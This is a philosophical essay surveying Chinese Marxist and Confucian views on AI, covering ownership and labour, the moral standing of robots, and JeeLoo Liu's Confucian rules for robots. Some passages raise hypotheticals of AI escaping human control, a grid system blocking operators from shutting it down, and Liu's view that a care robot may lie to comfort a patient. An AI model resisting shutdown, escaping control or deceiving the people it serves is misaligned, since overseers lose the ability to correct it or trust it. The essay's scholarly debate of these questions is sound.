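Wang Shuixing's prediction that people will keep the creative jobs has also held up poorly. Wang Shuixing quotes a remark that AI creates nothing new and only does what people already know how to do. Wang Yaqi describes a drug for fibrotic disease, now in phase-two trials, for which the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the biological target and to generate the molecule. If machines can do creative work too, people may not keep those jobs, and the hopeful case would then have to depend on free time.

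### AI under private ownership

In *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradoxes of Its Development"), Liu Haijun (2021) explains in more detail how ownership could turn a benefit into a harm, and describes three paradoxes.

The first concerns employment. Suppose ten bakers make a thousand loaves in an eight-hour day, and new ovens halve the labour needed. All ten could go home after four hours. But if the owner pays by the hour and wants to save on wages, five of them make the thousand loaves in eight hours and the other five lose their jobs. Liu Haijun argues that under private ownership workers can earn a living only while their labour is profitable to somebody, so when machines reduce the labour needed, workers lose jobs instead of working shorter days. He also thinks capital benefits from unemployment, because the unemployed put pressure on those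 in work and can fill jobs when business picks up.

Liu Haijun sees being without work as a problem only when it leaves people without income. A generous basic income would therefore solve most of the problem as he sees it, but on Sun's account the digital poor might still find their lives empty.

The second paradox concerns equality. AI makes a society richer, but an employer counts wages as a cost. Liu Haijun argues that wages have to be high enough for workers to live on and low enough that they need to come back to work the next day. If wages stay within those limits, output can grow a great deal without workers' share growing with it.

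In the third paradox, AI shows people's growing power over nature, yet people fear that it will enslave or replace them. Liu Haijun quotes Marx's remark that a spinning machine becomes capital only in certain social relations, and says the same of AI. In his view, the threat comes from competition for profit, which pushes companies to ignore the interests of society and even to provoke wars. He thinks people are almost certain to lose control of AI once capital uses it to make a profit.

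### Large models and living labour

In Marx's economics, only living labour, the work people are doing now, creates new value. A machine is the result of past labour and only passes on its own value. An oven that costs £10,000 and lasts for 100,000 loaves passes on ten pence to each loaf, and the baker's work creates the new value.

Large AI models are harder to fit into this scheme. Xiao Feng (2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* ("An Inquiry into Large AI Models Based on Marx's Theory of Objectified Labour"), regards a large model as past labour in which people have stored society's general intelligence. But unlike an oven, it can learn and develop, so the line between past and living labour blurs and can move.

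Wu and Li go further, crediting large models with intentionality, autonomy and a "capacity for valorization", meaning the expansion of value through production. They treat these characteristics as expressions of the general intellect and of human powers, which stops short of making the model a subject. They want to rethink the knowledge worker, a subject now becoming integrated with the machine. They describe this integration as joining passivity with agency, the static with the dynamic, and the transfer of value with its creation. On an ordinary Marxist reading, the machine supplies the first item in each pair and the human the second. A translator who revises a model's draft would then be part of a new kind of labouring subject, but the model on its own would not be one.

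This also does not make the model a moral agent. An ox helps bring in the harvest, but nobody holds it responsible for a bad one. Wu and Li do cast doubt on the argument from practice, which holds only if machines have no purposes at all.

Wen Xu (2025), in *From Large Industry to Large Models*, denies even the economic claim. Wen Xu argues that large models neither create value independently nor act autonomously, and that capital uses them to reorganise labour for profit. On this view, any value they seem to produce comes from people's digital labour. Testing could not easily settle this, because Marx's theory ties value to human labour. Engineers could measure how much a model adds to a translator's output, but a follower of Wen Xu could always credit the extra value to the people whose labour went into the model.

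### Would public ownership make AI safe?

There is a strong case that public ownership would reduce the economic dangers. The five dismissed bakers could share the shorter day without needing the owner's permission. It might also make accidents less likely, because a company that expects a rival to release a product soon has a reason to cut its own testing short, while an owner without rivals can wait. There is also an argument from fairness. Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified Digital-Intelligent Labour"), sees a contradiction in private companies monopolising large models, which are public in character because they serve as infrastructure for a whole society. Liu Haijun adds that knowledge does not run out when people share it, so private ownership of it depends on artificial rules such as patents. Liu is right about knowledge, but data centres and electricity are limited, and somebody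 would still have to decide who gets them.

Some authors make a bolder claim about present-day China. Li Mi (2021), in *人工智能的民生伦理审视* ("An Ethical Examination of AI and People's Livelihood"), associates AI under capitalism with "evil" for people's livelihoods and AI under Chinese socialism with "good". Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think open-source communities resist capital's monopoly but cannot break its control over technology. They look instead to China's "people-centred" policy and the state's ability to mobilise the whole country. But Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's large AI developers, have private shareholders and compete with each other, so China's record cannot show what would happen if private ownership were replaced, as Liu Haijun proposes.

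Public ownership does much less to prevent errors. A hospital program that misplaces a decimal point causes the same overdose whether a ministry or an investment fund owns it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to a socialist state. A defender of public ownership could plausibly blame secrecy and production targets, but public ownership did not prevent those problems. States can also race each other. Liu Haijun holds that without private ownership, countries would have no fundamental conflict of interests, yet Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in 1969.

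Liu Haijun anticipates the objection that AI differs from older machines because it can learn and upgrade itself. He first replies that even very intelligent robots may not surpass people at everything, and mentions that the AI of the time could not tie a shoelace. This reply gets weaker as the technology improves. His second reply is that enslaving or exterminating people requires consciousness, and machines do not know what they are doing or why. He argues that they have no interests of their own, so they cannot come into conflict with humanity unless people use them against other people.

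The reply that machines have no consciousness, even if true, only answers the fear that they will turn malicious. A machine with no interests of its own could still do harm. For example, a system that has to keep a power grid running might block its operators from switching it off because that would interrupt the supply. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Liu Haijun's own warning that capitalists will almost certainly lose control of AI. If a machine without consciousness can escape control because its makers were in a hurry, it could also escape because patient, public-spirited makers misunderstood how it worked.

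Wang Shuixing dismisses the end of humanity as a "counterfactual" risk, arguing that people who can invent AI can also invent institutions to govern it. Even if they can, the rules might come late. British factories burned coal for well over a century before the Clean Air Act of 1956. Wang Shuixing does warn that relying too heavily on immature AI could have severe, unforeseeable consequences, and this danger does not depend on who owns the system.

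Other Chinese scholars of Marxism see more danger in the machine itself. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilisation and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT"), Wang Xingfu (汪, 2023) asks whether an AI with humanlike consciousness, but without human limits on memory and stamina, might push people off the "throne".

Wang Yaqi makes the clearest concession. She notes that Marx judged machinery mainly in economic and class terms, whereas people today are more afraid that AI will escape human control, partly because they cannot see what it is learning. She therefore examines the technology's own characteristics alongside the social system. She wants lawyers and ethicists involved before developers build a system, and she wants engineers to turn value alignment into testable standards. She still credits Chinese socialism with a structural advantage in managing these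 risks. But one of the models she discusses is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. If a law from capitalist Europe can make AI safer, then people can get at least some of the protection they need without a change of ownership.

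## Confucian arguments for excluding machines from the moral community and for including them

Marxist authors on both sides of the ownership dispute treat AI mainly as something people make and use. Confucian authors more often start from the feelings that connect a person to other beings. Some would exclude machines from the moral community (all moral agents and moral patients) because machines have no such feelings. Others would include machines because they think the community includes everything. Both groups quote Mencius (fourth century BC) and the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529).

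### Compassion in Mencius

Mencius uses the example of a child about to fall into a well to argue that compassion comes before calculation. He says people feel alarm for the child, and not because they want to please the parents, win praise from the neighbours or stop the noise of crying. He describes only the feeling, and later readers add the rescue it prompts. Mencius calls compassion the "sprout" of *ren* and names three other sprouts. Shame can grow into a sense of what is right, deference into respect for rites, and a feeling for right and wrong into wisdom. He says that someone without these feelings is not human.

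Elsewhere Mencius says that humans differ only slightly from beasts, and that most people lose this difference while the noble person keeps it. Being human in his sense is therefore partly an achievement. A landlord who cheats his tenants for thirty years may let his compassion wither and become more like a beast, though he is still biologically human.

Despite this distinction, Mencius still treated animals as deserving moral concern. King Xuan of Qi saw a trembling ox being led to slaughter and, unable to bear it, ordered his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius asked him what the difference was, since the sheep was just as innocent. He then explained that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep, and praised his reaction as a way of practising *ren*. The ox is a moral patient because its fear matters, but it is not a moral agent because it cannot do wrong.

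### From beasts to machines

Hou summarises several papers from the 2018 Confucius Academy debate. In one, Wu Genyou argues that people should distinguish humans from machines to stop technology from alienating people and making society more unequal. He wants technical progress to serve people's "all-round development", a phrase that is more Marxist than Confucian. Dong Ping argues that the old distinction served to affirm human dignity and help people live worthwhile lives. He thinks the new distinction between humans and machines has the same purpose, and that AI should develop within the limits it sets.

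Neither Wu's argument nor Dong's depends on what robots lack. A robot that felt compassion could still put nurses out of work, so Wu would have the same reason to worry. This approach is quite faithful to Mencius, who was mainly urging people to cultivate themselves, but it doesn't show that a machine could never be a moral agent.

Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui argue that robots have no self-awareness and therefore no free will, and that morality rests on free will's power to govern itself. Without these, they say, a robot can respond neither rationally nor emotionally and cannot develop moral awareness. This argument sounds more like Kant than Mencius. In Mencius's example, people feel alarm when they see a child about to fall into a well, and he values the reaction partly because it is involuntary. Dai and Zuo's claim that robots cannot respond rationally also depends on a demanding sense of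 "rational", since a computer program, the Logic Theorist, was proving theorems in the 1950s.

### Fu Changzhen on feeling and seeing

Fu Changzhen, a philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai, stays closer to Mencius. In a 2019 article that Hou describes, she argues that people have a sense of responsibility because they can empathise, and that robots lack it. She distinguishes natural feeling from reactions to a situation. Humans have both, while a robot's "emotions" are probably only reactions. For example, a care robot and a nurse may both lower their voices when someone sobs, but the sobbing also upsets the nurse.

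Behaviour alone would not settle whether Fu is right. A rescue robot beside Mencius's well might reach the child faster than a frightened passer-by, and without the ulterior motives that Mencius rules out, such as wanting to please the parents, impress the neighbours or stop the crying. If Fu is right, it would still lack the passer-by's alarm. Her argument therefore depends on whether the robot feels anything. If "natural" instead meant "inborn", she would be excluding machines because of their origin, and the objection to Li and colleagues' definition of a subject would apply to her too.

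It is also unclear whether a moral agent needs compassion. A man who cheats his sister out of her inheritance may feel nothing for her, but he knows he is cheating, and she can rightly blame him. Mencius could reply that the man was born with compassion and neglected it. However, Fu's *Seeing and Unseen* (2026) cites the American scholar Bryan Van Norden, who reads Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, as denying that people have inborn moral desires. On this reading, people act well when their minds approve of an action and restrain their desires, and long training in rites changes what they enjoy. A being without inborn compassion could therefore become good. But Xunzi assumes that the learner already has desires to reshape, and it is doubtful that a machine has any.

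Fu's 2026 paper is mainly about the moment when compassion starts. She distinguishes looking (*shi*) from seeing (*jian*). The *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, warns that people whose minds are elsewhere look without seeing. For Fu, seeing involves the body and already includes a response. She cites Mencius's story about an age before burial, when people threw their dead parents into ditches. A son later passed his parent's body and saw foxes eating it and flies swarming over it. Sweat broke out on his forehead and he looked away, then went home for tools to cover the corpse without first working out a rule about burial.

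If compassion needed sight, though, nobody would owe anything to people in distant countries. Fu includes an answer from the twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi, who held that the compassionate heart is always present and only needs something to stir it. Zhu Xi thought the king's limited reaction was appropriate for an animal, but that the king could not have accepted the killing of an innocent person just because he did not see it. Fu also cites the philosopher He Huaihong, who thinks moral awareness begins with compassion but that compassion cannot finally justify an action. For example, the king's pity for the ox led him to spare it but did not justify killing the sheep.

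A security camera looks without seeing in Fu's sense, but she still offers Confucian compassion as a model for embodied AI, meaning systems that have a body and act in the physical world. She says emotion in such a system should arise as the machine perceives and acts, rather than from a separate module that labels faces "sad" or "angry". This view is much more hopeful than the one in her 2019 article, but she does not explain how engineers could tell whether a robot built this way had natural feeling or only a more convincing kind of reaction.

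### One body with all things

The Confucians who would include machines rely on the doctrine that all things form one body. Hou traces it to the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, which has the line "all things are one with me", and to the Confucian classic *Doctrine of the Mean*. According to the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a completely sincere person can fulfil their own nature, then that of other people and of things, and so help heaven and earth to nourish life.

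Peng Guoxiang, a historian of Confucianism at Zhejiang University, prefers to trace the Confucian doctrine to Mencius. In *王陽明的「萬物一體」觀及其意義* ("Wang Yangming's View of All Things as One Body and Its Significance"), he follows it through the Song dynasty, when Zhang Zai called all people his siblings and all things his companions. Some Song Confucians also tried to live by the idea. Zhou Dunyi let the grass grow outside his window because he felt akin to it, and Cheng Yi scolded the boy emperor for snapping off a branch in spring.

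Peng thinks the Daoist version leaves no room for compassion. When Zhuangzi's wife died, a friend found him singing and drumming on a basin. Zhuangzi explained that she had formed from *qi*, the stuff that makes up everything, and had now changed again, as the seasons do. This version makes people part of nature, which does not grieve, whereas the Confucian version makes other things part of *us*, so we feel it when something harms them. A Confucian might therefore have reason to regret scrapping a robot, while Zhuangzi would see it as another natural change.

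Wang Yangming sets out the Confucian version most fully in his *Inquiry on the Great Learning*, which his student Qian Dehong wrote down. In Peng's reading, Wang begins with the child at the well and then answers a series of objections. The first is that we pity the child because it is human like us, but we also cannot bear the cries of birds and animals facing slaughter. If that is because animals can perceive, we still feel sorry for broken plants, and if that is because plants are alive, we still feel regret at smashed tiles and stones. Wang concludes that a person's *ren* forms one body with all of them.

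Peng accepts that this argument appeals to experience and may have logical gaps. A roofer who throws away broken tiles all day without feeling regret has no reason to accept the last step, and even people who do feel something may only dislike waste.

### AI as an extension of people and as a friend

Two papers from 2020 that Hou summarises apply the doctrine to AI. Zhu Cheng argues that people should stress their unity with AI because it extends the human will by imitating humans, and because it is an object in the world, so people and the world of objects come together in it. This resembles Liu Fangxi's Marxist claim that machine intelligence is really human. But a plough also extends the farmer's will and is an object, so Zhu's reasons include every tool in the one body and give AI no special place there.

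Peng goes further and argues that anyone who accepts the doctrine should give up the human-centred view that AI is only a tool for people to control. He thinks this view underlies the fear that a conscious AI would threaten humanity, and that people who insist on it rule out living peacefully with AI. He would treat an AI with consciousness and feelings as a "human-like creature" that might become a friend.

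Peng is right that a machine we do not control is not necessarily an enemy. But people can fear AI without putting humans at the centre. A system that poisoned a river to cool its computers would kill the fish too, and someone who felt that they formed one body with the fish would have more reason to worry. Even if friendship with machines is possible, we still do not know how likely it is.

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, suggests in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that parts of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers, such as Peng, are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. Others are very alarmed. Hou reports that Zhao Tingyang, writing in 2018, thought an AI that could invent languages and reflect on its whole system would be like a god and a mortal danger to humanity. Zhao wanted designers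 to build in a self-destruct program.

Some Confucians also object to the idea of an AI friend. Bella Pei Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, criticises companies that promote chatbots as best friends who are always available. She points out that Confucians value the kind of solitude in which people can examine their motives without an audience. The classics tell the noble person to be especially watchful when alone. Friendship comes afterwards, when two people who are already trying to become good help each other to become better. A chatbot marketed with the promise that users will never be alone takes away the solitude that friendship needs.

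This is a good criticism of the product, but it does not rule out the AI friend Peng has in mind. A human companion who never left the room would do similar harm, and a conscious AI could learn when to leave someone alone. Her account of friendship is a bigger problem for Peng, because it requires both friends to work on their own character, and an AI could have feelings without doing so.

### Standing that comes from relationships

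Some philosophers in Europe and America have reached similar conclusions without drawing on Confucius. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) reject the usual way of deciding whose treatment matters, which is to pick a property that is enough for moral standing, such as the ability to suffer, and then check whether a being has it. They object that nobody can look inside another being to check. They also think people actually respond to a being first and only later name a property that justifies the response.

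Gunkel extends Levinas's idea of the "other" to robots. Coeckelbergh stresses that language and culture shape how a machine appears to us before we judge it.

King Xuan's pity for the ox fits their account, since he felt it before he had any theory about oxen. The sheep he substituted for the ox is harder to explain, because Mencius thought it was just as innocent, although the king had never encountered it. If moral standing came only from such encounters, the king would not have wronged the sheep by having it killed.

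Critics worry that relational accounts make moral standing depend on whatever a society happens to accept. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that standards can differ between cultures without everything being permitted. Once a community recognises a being's standing, they say, it becomes a social fact that no individual can undo. But low standing can be a social fact too. Yang Tongjin, who teaches at Guangxi University's School of Marxism, retells an example from the American ecologist Aldo Leopold. In Homer's epic, Odysseus comes home from war and hangs twelve slave women, and nobody condemns him, because slaves were property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh certainly want to criticise exclusions like this one, but to do so they need a reason that does not depend on how Odysseus's neighbours saw the women.

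Another objection is that a being's properties do matter, because they affect how people relate to it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties play a part, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. This answer is risky for robots, because a manufacturer could raise a product's moral standing by giving it larger eyes and a trembling voice.

Dai Yibin's "quasi-other", which also comes from Levinas, is more limited. A warehouse robot that moves boxes would not qualify, because it neither talks with people nor means anything to them. Since a quasi-other depends on us, it is closer to a ward than to the friend Peng describes.

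Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, turn the relational idea into a test of how hard a robot would be to replace in its network of social relations. The test measures how deeply the robot is embedded in people's interactions, how much they depend on what it does, and how attached they are to it. A companion robot that had spent eight years with a widower, reminding him to take his pills and talking with him about his wife, would score well on all three measures, while an identical robot still in its box would score zero.

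That difference makes sense if the test measures how much the widower would lose, but less sense if it measures what anyone owes the robot for its own sake, since the two machines are the same inside. Under the test, companies would also benefit from making their customers dependent. Nobody should apply it to people, because a hermit no one would miss has the same moral standing as anyone else.

### Robots, roof tiles and stones

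The one-body doctrine admits machines to the moral community more easily than any of these accounts, but at a low rank. Wang Yangming already included manufactured objects such as roof tiles, so a discarded phone deserves the same regret as a broken tile. But in the same passage, Wang notes that animals have perception and plants have life. A machine would presumably need one or the other to rank higher than a tile.

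Peng suggests that people should see the whole universe as a living body and everything in it as a subject with value. This would make a robot a living subject, but it would do the same for a stone, so the robot would rank no higher. To give AI a higher place, Peng relies on consciousness and feelings, the same features that Fu found missing. Peng and Fu therefore have little to disagree about if a machine feels nothing. Neither has grounds to call it a friend, and at most they would differ over how much to regret its destruction.

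Feelings alone are also an unreliable guide to whether a machine belongs in the moral community. In 2007 the *Washington Post* reported that an American army officer had stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot. The robot kept crawling forward as explosions blew off its legs one by one, and the officer called the test inhumane. He reacted much as King Xuan did to the frightened ox, but there is no reason to think the robot was afraid.

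Yang Tongjin offers four other reasons for ranking robots above stones, drawn from environmental ethics and robot ethics, not from Confucian texts. He is thinking of future robots more advanced than Ava, the humanlike machine in the film *Ex Machina*. One reason is that people who abuse robots may get used to cruelty and go on to abuse people. Another comes from Kant, who said that a man damages his own humanity if he shoots his old dog because it can no longer work. Yang thinks the same would be true of someone who mistreated a loyal robot.

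For these two reasons, how people treat robots matters more than how they treat gravel, since crushing stones does not make anyone cruel. But both reasons concern harm to people, so by themselves they do not make the robot a moral patient.

Yang's third reason is that we cannot see anyone's motives directly and already judge companies by what they do. He argues that if a robot behaves much as a person does, we should treat it much as we treat a person. This argument could give the robot moral standing of its own, but it would not satisfy Fu, who denies that similar behaviour shows similar feeling.

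Yang's fourth reason concerns sex robots. He argues that if their owners could ignore consent, people would come to accept rape as normal, so a decent community of humans and machines must treat such robots as moral patients. The danger is again mainly to people, and a law against selling the robots might prevent it without giving them moral standing.

Yang expects humans to become something like parents and guardians in a larger ethical household, with a duty to supervise and educate its robots. He arrives at this view by expanding the moral community one group at a time, as societies once extended concern from the family to the clan and later to all of humanity. Wang Yangming includes everything in the moral community from the start, so his difficulty is deciding what should take priority.

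### Graded love

Wang Yangming has to explain why people may use other things if all things are one body. His solution is the Confucian idea of graded love. Mencius said that the noble person is affectionate towards family, humane towards people in general and caring towards things. Guo Qiyong (2018), in *王阳明的生命关怀与生态智慧* ("Wang Yangming's Concern for Life and Ecological Wisdom"), explains that Wang fits this into the one body by arguing that our innate moral knowledge has a natural order. In a well-known conversation, Wang compares this order with the way our hands protect our heads, although both belong to us. He says that we love plants and animals, yet can bear to feed plants to animals and to slaughter animals for our parents, and that if there is only enough food to save one life, we can bear to save a parent and not a stranger.

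This is enough to guide action in many cases. If a care home catches fire, the staff should carry out the residents first, then the cat, and go back for the companion robot only if it is safe. People can include machines in the one body and still control them. If the robot malfunctions and starts to hurt people, the staff may switch it off or smash it, and regret this only as they would regret a broken tile.

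Graded love is much less helpful with the conscious AI that Peng imagines. If it belongs among "things", people may use it as they use oxen, and Peng should not call it a friend. If it belongs among people, it could become closer to someone than other people are. A woman who had talked to it every day for twenty years might then save it before a stranger's child, as Wang would save a parent before a passer-by, and few Confucians would accept that. Mencius did not have to consider the case because everything he knew of was obviously either human or not. According to Hou, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping found that people who met Jiajia, a conversational robot built at his university, clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing.

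Wang's appeal to what our hearts can bear does not settle the matter either, because what we can bear depends on whom we live with. Children who grow up with a talking robot may be unable to bear switching it off, yet able to bear news of a famine abroad. A Confucian would tell them to extend their compassion to the starving. That is sound advice, but it relies on a judgement about who matters more, which the children's feelings alone would not have led them to make.

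A robot would also have difficulty acting on graded love, since it has no parents to put first. JeeLoo Liu's rules for robots avoid this problem by starting from the machine's assigned role.

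## Confucian role ethics as a design for machines

JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, accepts that robots cannot have the inborn moral feelings Mencius described. She thinks engineers can still give them principles drawn from Confucian virtues. A robot that reliably acted on these principles would be what she calls an "artificial moral agent", whether or not it felt anything.

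### Liu's three rules

According to Hou, Liu's original paper takes one rule from each of three virtues in the *Analects*. In order of priority, they are:

1. *Zhong*: a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
2. *Shu*: a robot must not do to people what they would most dislike or least want, if it has another option.
3. *Ren*: a robot must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would break one of the rules above. It must also refuse to help with plans that are immoral or bring out the worst in people.

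*Confucian robotic ethics* (Liu 2023) uses *zhong*, often translated "loyalty", to mean loyalty to a role rather than to a master. Confucius praised a prime minister who was appointed and dismissed three times, showed neither joy nor resentment, and always briefed his successor. He also said that a loyal minister gives the ruler honest advice instead of obeying blindly. Liu puts the rule of loyalty to a role first because she thinks powerful machines should have narrow jobs. A nursing robot, for instance, should not decide whether a patient's life is worth living or help the patient die.

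*Shu* is harder to apply, because a robot has no desires and cannot ask what it would want in someone else's place. Liu would give the robot a ranking of human preferences, which it could refine through experience. Injury would rank very low, but severe injustice might rank even lower, and Liu accepts that a robot with the right role and ranking could join a revolt against abuse. She prefers the negative rule, "do not do to others what you would not want done to you", to "do as you would be done by" because people agree more about what they don't want. A host who loves chillies, for example, might follow the positive rule and serve them to everybody.

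The *ren* rule applies only when somebody asks for help. If a man wants to stop drinking, he can ask his household robot not to buy whisky, but the robot may not decide by itself to reform him.

### Asimov, Kant and utilitarianism

Liu compares her rules with three alternatives, mainly by testing them on the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

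Asimov's first law, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot at the lever in the trolley problem would break this law whether or not it pulled the lever. Liu cites an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot had to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when there was one to save. When there were two, it took so long to choose between them in almost half the trials that both fell. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity as a whole before individuals. Liu thinks this is worse, since people have defended eugenics and ethnic cleansing in the name of humanity.

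Liu raises two objections to building robots that follow Immanuel Kant's ethics, which might seem to suit machines because Kant thought that acts have moral worth only when people do them from duty, whatever they feel. A Kantian robot would do only what it could accept as a universal law for robots, and would never treat people merely as means. Liu argues that the rule about universal laws might paralyse the robot, because it would need either human intuition or a vast store of information about what would happen if every robot did the same. She also repeats Ryan Tonkens's argument that building such a robot would be wrong by Kant's own standards, because if the robot really were a moral agent, its makers would be using an agent merely as a means.

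This last argument could also be used against Liu, who wants robots to be moral agents but also wants to assign them their jobs. She can reply that her agents are only "functional" and lack the free will that Kant required, but a Kantian engineer could say the same about a robot that merely followed Kant's rules.

A utilitarian robot would choose whatever did the most good or prevented the most harm for everyone involved. Liu thinks such robots would be dangerous because they would lack the feelings that stop people from always doing what utilitarianism requires. A human surgeon who believed in maximising welfare would still recoil from killing one patient to supply organs to five others, but a robot would not.

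### The lever, the footbridge and the car

Under Liu's rules, a robot that drives the trolley should pull the lever. Its role is to cause as little harm as possible, and the *shu* rule does not forbid this because every option harms somebody. A robot passing by the lever has no such role, so it should not pull it, even though five people will die.

People also think that roles matter in emergencies. We expect a lifeguard, but not a tourist on the beach, to swim out to a drowning man in rough water. Yet we wouldn't tell the tourist not to try, whereas Liu does tell the robot not to pull the lever. She argues that people would want an autonomous machine not to act when both acting and not acting would lead to harm. This is a sensible precaution against machines that misjudge a situation, but it comes more from a worry about machines than from Confucius. It is also less convincing if the robot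 is well informed and could certainly save four lives.

In the footbridge version, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Liu says a Confucian robot would never do this, whatever its role. But this does not follow from the order of her rules. In her example, the robot is a safety inspector. If its role is to prevent deaths on the line, and its role comes first, the rules seem to require it to push him. Liu could answer that an inspector's role includes operating switches but not killing bystanders. That is surely right, but then the role must include limits on what the robot may do to people from the start.

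The same problem arises with the self-driving car. Liu says the car's role is to keep the person inside safe, so it should not drive into a tree to save a school bus or a group of pedestrians. She cites a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers. The researchers warned that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers in such cases could lead to more deaths, because people would take longer to switch to safer cars.

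This is a practical argument for protecting passengers, but it does not show that a driver's role requires it. A human taxi driver has duties to pedestrians as well as to the passenger. Liu defines the trolley driver's role as reducing total harm and the car's role as protecting its occupant, and these definitions decide both cases before any virtue comes into play.

### Two Chinese critics

According to Hou's summary, Wu Tongli objects that trolley problems like these leave out too much of real moral life. A car might reasonably put a pregnant pedestrian or a child ahead of its passenger, and Liu's rule does not account for this. Wu calls Liu's position "ideal rule-ism", the belief that designers can write a set of rules for every moral situation and that a machine that follows them will avoid trouble.

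Wu thinks this distorts the three virtues. Liu turns *zhong* into doing one's job, *shu* into a list of forbidden acts, and *ren* into asking permission before doing good and refusing to help with evil. For Wu, the virtues concern how a person responds to others in a particular community and situation. A good daughter-in-law at a family dinner, for example, notices that her father-in-law is embarrassed about his hearing and moves to the seat beside him. No rule told her to, and the same gesture might annoy him next week.

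In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) discusses a more general form of this objection. Confucius said that the noble person is not a vessel, meaning a tool with one fixed use, and many scholars therefore regard a "Confucian AI" as a contradiction in terms. Seok disagrees, but only because he thinks a system could learn its virtues by playing a particular role with particular people. He does not think programming in general rules would be enough.

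In her 2023 chapter, Liu partly answers Wu, though she mentions neither Wu nor Fang Xudong, her other Chinese critic. She now proposes seven rules, with the role still first, *shu* second and *ren* last. The new rules require the robot to be trustworthy, to judge flexibly what suits the situation, to be humble, and to respect its task and the people it talks to. The robot would also learn from a large collection of examples of how virtuous people behave. A trustworthy robot could still lie, since Liu thinks a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice. The care robot could therefore lie to comfort the widow with Alzheimer's disease, if good nurses would do the same.

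Liu (2022) had already moved in this direction in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*. According to Di Toro, Liu proposed that programmers create an environment in which the machine can learn to act acceptably. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, an appeal for volunteers, Liu asked the public which virtue a robot should follow in conflicts such as loyalty against humaneness or obedience against righteousness. This suggests she does not regard the ranking of the virtues as settled.

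A rule requiring a robot to be flexible does not specify how. In the newer version, examples would have to provide most of that guidance, and Liu admits that collecting them would be daunting. But she no longer believes, if she ever did, that a short list of commands can cover everything.

Liu's answer also brings her closer to Wu's other claim, that an AI which can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules to reach a decision has real autonomy, and that people should recognise it as a moral subject. Liu's flexible robot seems to meet this condition, but the condition is probably too easy to meet. A spam filter judges each message without help and changes its rules as spammers change their tactics, but nobody thinks it wrongs a person when it deletes their job offer. Wu would need to add that the system understands the rules as moral ones, or at least can give reasons for changing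 them.

Fang argues that Liu's robots would be either stupid or callous. If they must never act on their own judgement, Fang says, designers will have to keep their intelligence so low that they are just machines. This does not follow. A court interpreter may know the law better than the defendant's solicitor and still not offer legal advice. People can be very intelligent and stay within a role, and it is not obvious why a machine could not.

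The charge of callousness is more serious. Fang argues that a robot that puts its role first might ignore Mencius's child at the well, whereas Confucians praise people who act from *ren* or conscience. Suppose a delivery robot passes the well with a parcel. Rescuing the child harms nobody, so the *shu* rule allows it, and the newer rule about flexibility may recommend it. But Liu still says that no decision a robot makes in special circumstances may violate its duty. If stopping would make the parcel late, the robot should apparently drive on. The *ren* rule would not change this, because it applies only on request, which a toddler cannot make, and it concerns moral improvement.

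Liu could answer Fang's objection by including a duty to rescue in every role. Human roles already include this duty, since a postman who let a child drown could not excuse himself by saying he had mail to deliver. But care for others would then take priority over the assigned task, at least in emergencies, which reverses the order in Liu's rules. She would also have to accept some of the risk that made her prefer inactive robots, because a robot that watches for emergencies will sometimes mistake a safe situation for an emergency.

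### Role duties without rights

Seok also discusses a 2023 proposal by the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler that society should give robots role obligations but no rights. They argue that rights set people and machines against each other, while shared roles encourage them to work as a team.

Kim and Strudler's argument starts from *li*, the rites, and one example is a handshake. Each person does their part without forcing the other's arm up and down, and together they show that they take each other seriously. On this account, people gain their worth by taking part in such exchanges properly, much as dancers create a beautiful ballet by making the right moves at the right time. Kim and Strudler argue that a robot could become a "rites-bearer" by doing its part too. They admit that present robots lack the mental and emotional abilities for this, but expect later ones to come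 close enough.

They compare the arrangement to a basketball team. If the point guard ignores an unmarked teammate under the basket, she has played badly and the whole team can complain, but nobody would say she violated her teammate's *right* to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly damages a rescue robot during a test fails in her duty to the project, and her colleagues can blame her without supposing that the robot had a right to safety.

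A duty without a matching claim is coherent. Many people think they ought to give to charity, though no particular charity can demand their money. A robot could therefore have a duty to hand its operator the right tool without having a claim on the operator in return.

Whether this is fair depends on what the robot is. If nothing can go well or badly for it, it loses nothing by having no rights. But then its "duties" may be little more than a product specification, and it seems odd to blame it for neglecting them. If it can understand its duties and suffer, the arrangement looks much worse. Courts in the American South before the Civil War punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them nearly all the rights of a person. The law was coherent enough for judges to apply, but it was deeply unjust.

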